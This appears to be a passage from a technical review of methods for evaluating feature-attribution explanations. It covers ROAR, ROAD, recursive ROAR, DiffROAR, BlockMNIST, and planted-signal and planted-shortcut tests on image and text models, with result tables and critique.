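The test of how much real masks reveal used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and eight attribution methods: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. Some networks were trained only on the masks, as black-and-white patterns without any of the photographs' pixels. With masks from SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for networks trained on the full photographs. A small network trained to tell original pixels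 from filled ones made almost no mistakes when the filling was a fixed colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

The masks probably reveal the class partly by tracing the object's outline. They may also reveal the original network's prediction, since each map was computed to explain it. If a new network can detect the mask, its accuracy should not fall far below what it could reach from the mask alone. A method whose masks clearly identify the class will then score badly in ROAR, no matter how important the removed pixels were.

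### Filling the gaps instead of retraining

Rong and colleagues tried to hide the mask by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their averages depend on one another, so the method solves all the equations together. The method, called noisy linear imputation, also adds a little random noise to each value, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise an exact average. It made filled pixels much harder to detect, though not undetectable. They also tried a generative network, which hid the mask better but sometimes added false details, such as new markings on a dog's coat.

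The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the top-scored pixels, as ranked by SmoothGrad on integrated gradients. Guessing would give 10%.

| Filling and network | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour, new network | 74.9% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Neighbour average, new network | 69.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Fixed colour, original network | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
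| Neighbour average, original network | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% |

When removed pixels are filled with a fixed colour, the retrained networks are equally accurate whether a tenth or half of the pixels are missing, as we would expect if they were using the mask itself to classify images. Filling the pixels from their neighbours instead lowers the retrained networks' accuracy by 5 to 8 points but raises the original network's, because its inputs no longer contain conspicuous blocks of colour.

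The choice of filling also changes which methods look best. Rong and colleagues ranked the eight methods twice, once by removing the top-scored pixels first and once by removing the lowest-scored first, and retrained each time. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With neighbour averages, the correlation was 0.61. SmoothGrad on integrated gradients was the worst of its family in one order and the best in the other with a fixed colour, but came first in both with neighbour averages. VarGrad, which had done well in the original ROAR experiments, came last among the versions of integrated gradients with neighbour averages. The networks and photographs differed from those in the original experiments, so this does not overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that ROAR's rankings depend heavily on the filling.

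They then compared how the attribution methods ranked when tested on retrained networks and on the original network. When they replaced removed pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.15. When they used averages of neighbouring pixels instead, it was 0.84 if they removed the top-scored pixels first and 0.94 if they removed the lowest-scored first. They concluded that retraining is no longer necessary, and called the version without it ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

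ROAD requires less computation than retraining, but it is relevant to the reviewer's objection mainly because it tests the network that the maps describe. In the illustration with four features, the original model would fail as soon as $x_1$ was removed, if the filling did not restore it. This condition is hard to meet in photographs because neighbouring pixels are so alike. An average of the neighbours restores most of what an isolated pixel contained, so maps made of scattered specks are at a disadvantage.

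The evidence for dropping retraining also has limits. The two versions agree on the order of the methods but not on accuracy. With 90% of the pixels missing, accuracy is 24.6% without retraining and 60.4% with it, so a good deal of distribution shift probably remains. On Food-101, where the team trained over 1,000 networks, the rankings with and without retraining still agreed closely, but this does not prove that either version is right. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, the two removal orders agreed slightly less when pixels were replaced with neighbour averages than with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement between the orders may not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

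### Recomputing the scores after each round

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) keeps the retraining step but addresses redundancy. In its test for text classifiers, Recursive ROAR, researchers train a model, compute attribution scores for every text, and replace the highest-scoring tenth of the words with a neutral placeholder. They then train a new model on the altered texts, compute new scores from that model, and mask another tenth, repeating this until every word is masked.

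A film review might call the film great and add that the reviewer liked it. A model might use only "great", so a faithful method would give "liked" a low score. In ordinary ROAR, "liked" could remain through many rounds and keep accuracy high. In the recursive version, the second model is trained without "great" and has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks "liked" first and the next round removes it. With the four features above, the faithful method would remove $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and get the best possible score.

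Madsen and colleagues compared recursive ROAR with ordinary ROAR on the 16-feature toy problem from the original ROAR paper, using the weights of a linear model as the attribution scores. The recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, and ordinary ROAR did worse.

Recomputing the scores removes the penalty on faithful methods, but it does not expose every unfaithful one. In the illustration, a method that wrongly ranks $x_2$ first would rank $x_1$ first in the next round, because $x_1$ is the only informative feature left, and would get the same perfect score. The recomputed scores also describe the retrained models rather than the original. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot evaluate the explanation of one specific model, only how well a method works for a type of model on a given task. This helps in choosing a method, but less in deciding whether to trust a particular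 map.

They tested four kinds of score on eight datasets. The scores were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and attention, the weights with which some networks combine the words of a text. They used two models, a small recurrent network with an attention layer and RoBERTa, a larger pretrained language model, for which they left out attention. To sum up each result in one number, let $p(t)$ be the model's performance after masking the fraction $t$ of the words that a method ranks highest, and $b(t)$ its performance after masking the same fraction at random. The score is

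$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big[b(t) - p(t)\big]\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big[b(t) - b(1)\big]\,dt}$$

A method that does no better than random masking scores 0%, and one that immediately brings performance down to the level of fully masked text scores 100%. For five of the datasets, the results were:

| Dataset | Attention, recurrent | Gradient, recurrent | Integrated gradients, recurrent | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
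|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 15.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 26.1% | 32.9% |
| Logical relation of two sentences (SNLI) | 36.5% | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 66.5% | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| Questions needing three facts (bAbI-3) | 77.7% | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

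No method is consistently best. Integrated gradients has the highest score for RoBERTa on SNLI but does worse than random for the recurrent network on the same data. It also needs about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, and Madsen and colleagues consider the extra computation rarely worthwhile.

The methods compare much more favourably with random guessing here than they did on photographs. Of the 56 combinations of method, model and dataset, 53 score above zero, 48 of them by more than the margin of error. The three that score below zero all use gradient times input or integrated gradients, which can give features negative scores, so the sign issue may contribute here too.

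Recomputing the scores made the clearest difference on the diabetes records, which are about 2,200 words long and repeat a lot of information. The gradient beat random masking there only in the recursive version. Masking a tenth of the text at a time still leaves some redundancy, because one round can remove several unimportant words while a copy of an important one survives. Masking about 51 words in a single round, as ranked by integrated gradients, lowered RoBERTa's performance on these records to 65%. Masking only ten words, with retraining and new scores after each one, lowered it to 55%.

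Masking text can also leak the class. Suppose a method ranks "bad" highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones, so masking removes it only from the negative reviews. Any review that still contains "bad" must then be positive, and a model retrained on the masked reviews can become more accurate even though they contain less information. Madsen and colleagues saw performance rise this way with RoBERTa on bAbI-3. They computed the scores for the correct label because scores for a wrong prediction would point to words whose removal helps the model, but this choice lets the masks reveal the label. They argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. They also argue that the recursive version reduces leakage, because once "bad" becomes a clue to positive reviews, a good method will remove it there too.

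*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) introduced a later version that needs no retraining between rounds. Experimenters first fine-tune the model on masked text, so that missing words are normal input for it. They then mask words and recompute the scores in rounds, checking that the masked texts still resemble what the model has seen. The result describes the same model that makes the predictions, which answers the reviewer's objection, but only for models prepared in this way.

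### Comparing the top and bottom of a ranking

Shah and colleagues changed the comparison that ROAR makes. They wanted to test a common assumption about the input gradient, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They argue that this requires comparing high-ranked pixels with low-ranked ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, therefore trains one set of networks on images that keep only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$ per cent:

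$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% \text{ kept} - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\% \text{ kept}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the low-ranked pixels were more informative than the high-ranked ones. Applying the same subtraction to the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues given above, for a tenth of the pixels, gives 0.9 points for the gradient, 2.2 for integrated gradients, and 52.2 for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients. On this measure, the base methods are slightly better than random instead of worse, but they still score far below the squared averages.

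Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient and averaged the results over five runs. They tested ordinary networks and adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to provoke mistakes.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Two hidden layers | Better than random | Much better than random |
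| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Two hidden layers | About the same as random | Better than random |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Worse than random for $k$ below 40% | Better than random |
| ImageNet photographs in 10 groups | ResNet-18 | Worse than random for $k$ below 40% | Better than random |

The results varied somewhat between network designs. When a fifth of the pixels were kept on CIFAR-10, the score was about −5 points for one other standard network and +1 and +2 for two more, compared with about 15 for the same designs after adversarial training. The sign issue cannot explain the negative scores, because the ranking ignores sign. A signed version did better than the unsigned one on CIFAR-10 when fewer than half of the pixels were kept, whereas on ImageNet, squaring the gradient, which removes its sign, had improved its results.

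A negative score does not necessarily mean that the gradient points away from the object. If the top-ranked pixels are clustered and the bottom-ranked ones are scattered over the picture, the scattered ones may give a new network more information, as random pixels do. DiffROAR also shares ROAR's problem with redundancy. In the illustration, the faithful ranking $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ scores zero at $k = 25\%$ because $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone both allow perfect accuracy. Replacing the black filling with random noise did not change the results on CIFAR-10, but noise can be just as visible as black, so this does not rule out mask leakage.

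The improvement with adversarial training comes more from the networks than from the attribution method. The gradient is calculated the same way in both cases, but it seems easier to interpret for the adversarially trained networks, which were less accurate on ordinary images.

### A block without information

Because DiffROAR depends on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the class information was. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern of lines.

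Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. To check whether the networks relied on the null block, the researchers blacked it out, and the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. This comparison involves no retrained network, so it supports the DiffROAR results without relying on their main assumption.

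Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradient maps of ordinary networks now highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

They also proved that the effect can occur in a simpler setting. In its simplest form, an input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the class. Adding up the first five numbers gives the right answer every time:

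$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The gradient of this function is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same kind of gradient, even though it could in principle single out the position that matters. Networks they trained on these data behaved this way.

The gradient is right about this function, since putting a 1 in any of the first five places would change the output. Similarly, turning part of the null block into a digit would probably change a BlockMNIST network's answer. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that someone looking at the map is likely to conclude that the network relied on the square pattern. Gradient times input would avoid this mistake in the simple example, because it is zero wherever the input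 is zero.

On BlockMNIST itself, however, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the null block too. The occlusion result is the most puzzling, because occlusion directly measures how much the score changes when a patch is covered. If covering part of the null block changes the score, the network's output depends on that block to some extent, even if the predicted class does not. The patch might have looked like part of a digit. But the reliance check compared only predicted classes, so it cannot rule out that the networks used the null block as weak evidence, for example by detecting that it contained no digit.

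## 2021–2022: Planted signals in photographs, medical scans and text

The BlockMNIST experiments did not establish whether the networks used the null block as weak evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) reduced this kind of doubt by scrambling the labels so that only the planted signal could predict them.

Their motivating case is a collection of X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The centre has far more cancer cases, and its images have a timestamp in the corner. A network trained on the collection could learn to recognise tumours, timestamps or both, so nobody could know in advance which a faithful map should highlight.

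### Making the planted signal the only clue

The procedure for a task with two classes is as follows:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$ the new labels are coin tosses, so the original picture contains no information about them.
2. Edit the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image and leaving the negative ones alone.
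3. Train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on test images treated in the same way.
4. Compute attribution maps and measure how much of the attribution falls on the region that the edit can affect.

A network that ignores the edit has an average accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so high accuracy is used to check that a network relies on the edit. At $r = 0.5$, the chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right by luck is less than one in $10^{40}$.

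Zhou and colleagues also checked the planted backgrounds from the 2020 debugging tests. A network they trained on those pictures was accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal, so a map that highlighted the animal would not necessarily have been wrong.

The region in step 4 must include every place where an edit could appear. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the empty top edge, and a faithful map should then highlight that edge. A test that counted only the watermark at the bottom would score this map as wrong.

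### How much of the map falls on the signal

The measure is the share of the total attribution inside the region $F$. With $s_i$ for the score of pixel $i$,

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on 2,000 photographs of two similar bird species with randomly assigned labels. Each network's training set used one of five edits: blur around the edge, a darkened centre, a colour shift in a stripe, random noise in a stripe, or a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, an ideal attribution map would place close to 100% of its attribution in the edited region, while a random map would place a share equal to the region's share of the picture.

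None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Its success depended heavily on the kind of edit, which is awkward for a developer who doesn't know what kind of artefact to expect.

The target of 100% is strict, though. Suppose the region covers 5% of the picture and its pixels are ten times as bright as the rest. Anyone looking at the map would notice the region at once, yet its share is only

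$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 34\%$$

As with the null block in BlockMNIST, the bird may change the class score slightly without changing the predicted class, and a faithful map would then attribute some importance to the bird. A share of 69% is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it looks. It is more worrying that most methods did not respond to changes in how the network worked. As a network's accuracy rises during training on these data, it must be relying more on the edit, so the share should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend for other combinations was slight or noisy.

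The methods often did better when the clue was a watermark's presence than when it was its absence. Zhou and colleagues think that the network detects watermarks and outputs "negative" by default when there is none. This is hard to show in a heatmap. With occlusion, for example, covering a watermark changes the network's output, but covering the empty corner of an image without one changes nothing. The corner therefore gets an attribution of zero, even though its emptiness is the only reason for the output. LIME has the same difficulty because it can hide a watermark but cannot add one.

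They also varied how conspicuous each edit was, for instance by printing the watermark in letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. Again, only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent trend. It did better with larger letters, whereas users need the most help with the artefacts that are hardest to see.

Coin-toss labels produce an odd network that has learned nothing about birds. To get closer to ordinary practice, Zhou and colleagues trained 120 more networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, so that the birds were useful as well. No single share is then correct, but the Shapley rule gives a lower limit. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the accuracy attainable with only the edit $M$, only the original picture $O$, both, or neither. The credit for the edit is

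$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

For a perfectly accurate network, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5 and $a(O)$ is at most $r$. The edit should therefore get a share of at least $1.5 - r$ of the total credit, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. With watermarks, SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose, as expected, and the gradient stayed within the permitted range for images that had the watermark. Neither result held for other edits. But the formula divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while an attribution map divides up one output, so a method could be right about the output without matching the formula.

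### The word "the" in beer reviews

The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, gave them random labels, and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They then trained a recurrent network with an attention layer, which reached over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the network's attention.

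In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were also all the same within a review, but chosen at random, so they were decoys. The results over 11 training runs were:

| Where the informative articles are | Share of words, informative articles | Attention on them | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
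| First half | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| Second half | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |

One network's attention was almost entirely on the informative articles, but retraining the same design on the same data usually did not reproduce this. When the informative articles were in the second half, the decoys got about as much attention as the informative articles.

Low attention on an article does not show that the network ignored it. The network first processes the review in both directions and builds a summary at each word that includes information from its neighbours. The attention layer weighs these summaries, so it can get information about an article from the summary at the next word. Even so, someone who reads the weights as the importance of the words will be misled.

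Rationale models avoid this problem by design. One part of the network selects a few words, and another part classifies the text from those words alone. When articles were the only clue, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly. When decoys were present, some models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, missed informative articles and selected decoys instead. The classifier receives all the selected words but may not need every one.

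### Tags, stripes and blur

Zhou and colleagues always knew where to measure, whereas Adebayo and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on unknown spurious correlation, consider an engineer who does not. She receives a trained network for grading knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on some of the scans. They wanted to know whether an explanation would alert her.

They used three collections of images: hand X-rays in five classes of bone age, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background in one class of each collection. In the hand X-rays, for example, the letters "MGH" marked children in the pre-puberty class.

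To compute the spurious score, their measure of reliance on the signal, they take images that the network does not assign to the planted class, add the signal, and measure the fraction that the network now assigns to that class. They call a network spurious if the fraction is above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it is below 0.1 for every signal and class. This checks reliance more directly than accuracy does because only the signal changes.

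The study covers the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compares maps by structural similarity (SSIM), the index used in the 2020 tests. It asks three things:

- When the user knows the signal and looks at an image that contains it, does the spurious network's map resemble a mask of the signal alone?
- When the user doesn't know the signal and looks at ordinary images, does the spurious network's map differ from a normal network's map?
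- When an image contains the signal but the network ignores it, does the map point to the signal anyway?

For known tags, the similarity to the mask was typically above 0.65 on the hand X-rays. On the knee X-rays it was only about 0.5 for every method except guided backpropagation. The results for stripes were similar. All four methods did badly with blur, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35.

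The large area that blur covers probably isn't the main reason for the low scores. A map with a few bright spots might look unlike a large mask even if it were right, but the same methods scored between 0.58 and 0.70 against a mask of the whole background in the 2020 experiment with birds and dogs. Another possible reason is that blur consists of missing detail, which leaves nothing in particular to highlight. However, another table in the appendix gives similarities between 0.49 and 0.92 for blur on the hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures.

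For ordinary scans without the tag, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The evidence is clearest for guided backpropagation, whose maps for spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75 on the hand X-rays. For the other methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so their maps did change. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with. Two normal networks trained from different random starts might also produce different maps, so even an engineer with a second network could not easily tell whether the tag caused the difference.

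The study therefore advises that, to confirm a suspicion about a tag, the engineer has to use images that contain it and compute the map for the class that goes with it. Scans without the tag, or maps for another class, may reveal nothing, so an attribution method can help her check a hypothesis only after she has thought of it.

### Maps that point to an unused signal

The third question produced the most damaging result. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged images to networks that did not rely on the tag, the maps still resembled the tag's mask, with a similarity above 0.4 in every case. The table compares these figures with those for networks that did rely on the tag.

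| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag ignored | Knees, tag used | Knees, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

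A useful method should score high when the network uses the tag and low when it doesn't. The difference between the two scores is 0.09 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays. On the dog photographs it nearly disappears, and for the gradient it is negative. The high scores for known tags on the dog photographs are therefore almost no evidence that the maps reflect what the network uses.

SSIM may be part of the problem because it gives higher scores to images that share dark areas, and a mask of a small tag is almost entirely black, as are many attribution maps. This would raise the scores in both columns, and the figure of 0.65 would then overstate how well the methods find a known tag. The gap between the columns is probably the fairest measure. It suggests that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation distinguish the two kinds of network moderately well on hand X-rays, and that no method does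 so on dogs.

Guided backpropagation has the highest similarity whether or not the network uses the tag, which fits earlier findings that it traces edges regardless of the network.

### What users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores from TCAV, the training images with most influence on the prediction, or the predictions alone. The median ratings were:

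| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, spurious network | Informed, normal network | Informed, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No uninformed group clearly rejected the spurious network, and among the informed groups only the one with TCAV did. The maps helped somewhat, since uninformed people who saw them rated the spurious network a point lower than people who saw only predictions. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would not withdraw a classifier over a neutral rating.

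Telling people about spurious signals did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad, although knowing the signal matters a great deal when experimenters compare maps with masks. TCAV had an advantage here because it scores a named concept. A participant who sees a high score for "tag" has little left to interpret, whereas one with a heatmap has to notice the tag, decide that it is bright enough to matter, and infer that the network is faulty. However, TCAV also missed the blur, and like the maps, it does not reveal a signal that nobody thinks to test.

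Adebayo and colleagues end by suggesting that the problem may need a completely different kind of method. Adebayo later helped develop the language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Its developers trained the model from the start to make its explanations part of its computation.

### Planted words

Text offers simpler signals than photographs, because a word is either present or absent and has a definite position. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this to test how often attribution methods rank a planted shortcut at the top. They had seen how much the methods could disagree. In one film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and two others gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier judged films by the people in them would not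 know which method to trust.

They planted three kinds of shortcut in texts with two classes:

- A single invented word that gives away the label.
- A word that gives away the label only if a second invented word is also present.
- A pair of invented words whose order determines the label.

The two-word versions imitate shortcuts that classifiers have learned from real data. For example, if a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", some classifiers ignore most of the text. A "3" alone would not have this effect.

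In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post on the same experiments, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of the ordered pair. The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If "zeroa" appears without "onea", the review keeps its original positive label. Examples of this second kind stop the model from learning that either word is enough by itself to determine the label, and they make the invented words less unusual.

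Bastings and colleagues added altered texts equal to 20% of the original data and kept the rest, so the models also had to learn the real task. They used two sets of film reviews, SST2 (about 20 words per text) and IMDB (about 200), and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The models were an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, and BERT, which is a larger language model pretrained on general text.

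Their reliance check used test texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, which shows that nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models had learned the shortcut alongside the ordinary task. The results were very similar when the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, which makes it harder to argue that the models were using the sentiment.

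The main measure, precision, is the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting one word for the single-word shortcut and two for the others. For BERT, the results on film reviews included:

| Method and setting | SST2, one word | SST2, word in context | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, one word | IMDB, word in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
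| Gradient, mean of vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

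The plain gradient, the oldest of these methods, found the shortcuts almost every time. Gradient times input missed the single-word shortcut in SST2 71% of the time. That is still much better than picking one of 20 words at random, but it would usually direct a developer looking for a fault to the wrong word.

The ranking of the methods changes with the model. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-word shortcut, while the gradient's precision was only about 0.5 on most of the two-word shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its design lets signals skip layers. Success on a simple shortcut did not carry over to harder ones either. On the LSTM, gradient times input fell from a perfect score to 0.35 when the shortcut in IMDB consisted of a word in context.

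With two planted words, methods with a precision of 0.5 can produce very different rankings, since a method may always find one word but rank the other far down. Bastings and colleagues therefore also measured how many top-ranked words it takes to include both. On the toxic comments, two versions of the LSTM's gradient had precisions of 0.56 and 0.60 for the ordered pair. The version with the lower precision needed the top 13 words on average, and the other needed 21.

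### The same gradient with two settings

The largest difference in the table comes from how each word's gradient is turned into a single score, a step many users would overlook. A language model represents each word as a vector of several hundred numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a vector. The score can be the vector's length, $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$, or the mean of its entries.

Suppose the gradient is $(3, -3, 1, -1)$ for the shortcut word and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ for an unimportant one. Ranking the words by gradient length (about 4.5 versus 0.2) puts the shortcut first, but ranking them by mean (0 versus 0.1) puts it second, because large positive and negative entries cancel in the mean, much as they do across noisy copies in SmoothGrad. With BERT, the choice between length and mean alone changed the precision from almost perfect to about 0.4.

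Other researchers had dismissed the length because it is always positive and so cannot show whether a word counts for or against the prediction. This matters little for finding a shortcut, because the developer first needs to know that the model uses the word at all. Bastings and colleagues point to a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which combined scores by the mean and found single-word shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time. They attribute the poor result to the setting.

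Integrated gradients depend just as much on the baseline. With a zero vector as the baseline, precision for the single word in IMDB was 0.59. It rose to 0.99 with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, and fell to 0.28 with the padding token, which fills up short texts. Taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made little difference. LIME did better with 1,000 random samples than with 100, and usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token.

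An evaluation of "integrated gradients" or "the gradient" is therefore incomplete unless it states the settings used. Sarpong and Commey argue the same for attribution methods in general and propose a ten-item checklist of choices that studies should report.

Filippova and Ebert recommend using the length of the gradient to check BERT classifiers for simple word shortcuts. This seems reasonable, within limits. Each model was trained only once, and all the texts are in English and labelled with one of two classes. The precision scores come only from models that use the shortcut, on texts that contain it, so they cover the favourable case of a known signal and don't estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

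The recommendation also does not extend to ordinary words. In the recursive ROAR tests described above, which included RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, integrated gradients scored higher than the gradient with RoBERTa on both sets of film reviews. A planted shortcut concentrates all the evidence in one or two words, while an ordinary review spreads it over many, and different methods may work better in each case.

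### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) extended planted words to larger language models by inserting actors' names into film reviews so that the names predicted the label. This is closer to a real fault than "zeroa", because the names already appeared in the model's earlier training data. By altering the model's internal activations, the paper found that early layers add information to the names, and that certain attention heads (components that move information between words) in later layers then pick up the names and change the prediction.

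They used these heads to build a new attribution method, which separated the names from other words better than existing methods did. So planted shortcuts can still distinguish between methods on newer models. But the new method came out of a study of this kind of shortcut, which gave it an advantage over the existing ones. Success on shortcuts that work differently, such as an ordered pair, would be more convincing.

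In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) planted sentiment in single sentences instead of training data, and scored the model's internal features instead of words. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into 32,768 more interpretable features. They either added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. They checked whether attribution methods gave higher scores to the features that had changed than to others.

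A changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions and 52% of the time for deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. This closely resembles the result with watermarks in bird photographs, and the reason may be similar. Several of these methods multiply by the feature's value, so a feature that the deletion has switched off receives little or no attribution.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much more than with the measured effect of changing each feature. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The low agreement with measured effects is harder to interpret, because the attributions were for a small classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the effects were changes in how GPT-2 scored "wonderful" relative to "awful". The classifier's output and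 GPT-2's scores may depend on different features.

Papers introducing other new attribution methods for language models have used deletion tests without a planted signal. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, removed words from the input of six language models and report that their best methods beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also covers six models, using four measures based on altering or removing parts of the prompt. These tests work on any text and need no special training, which is an advantage when models are expensive to train. But they provide no known correct attributions to check against, and they face the usual objection about distribution shift. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that methods differ in how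 large their scores are and how many words they spread them over, which can affect the test results.

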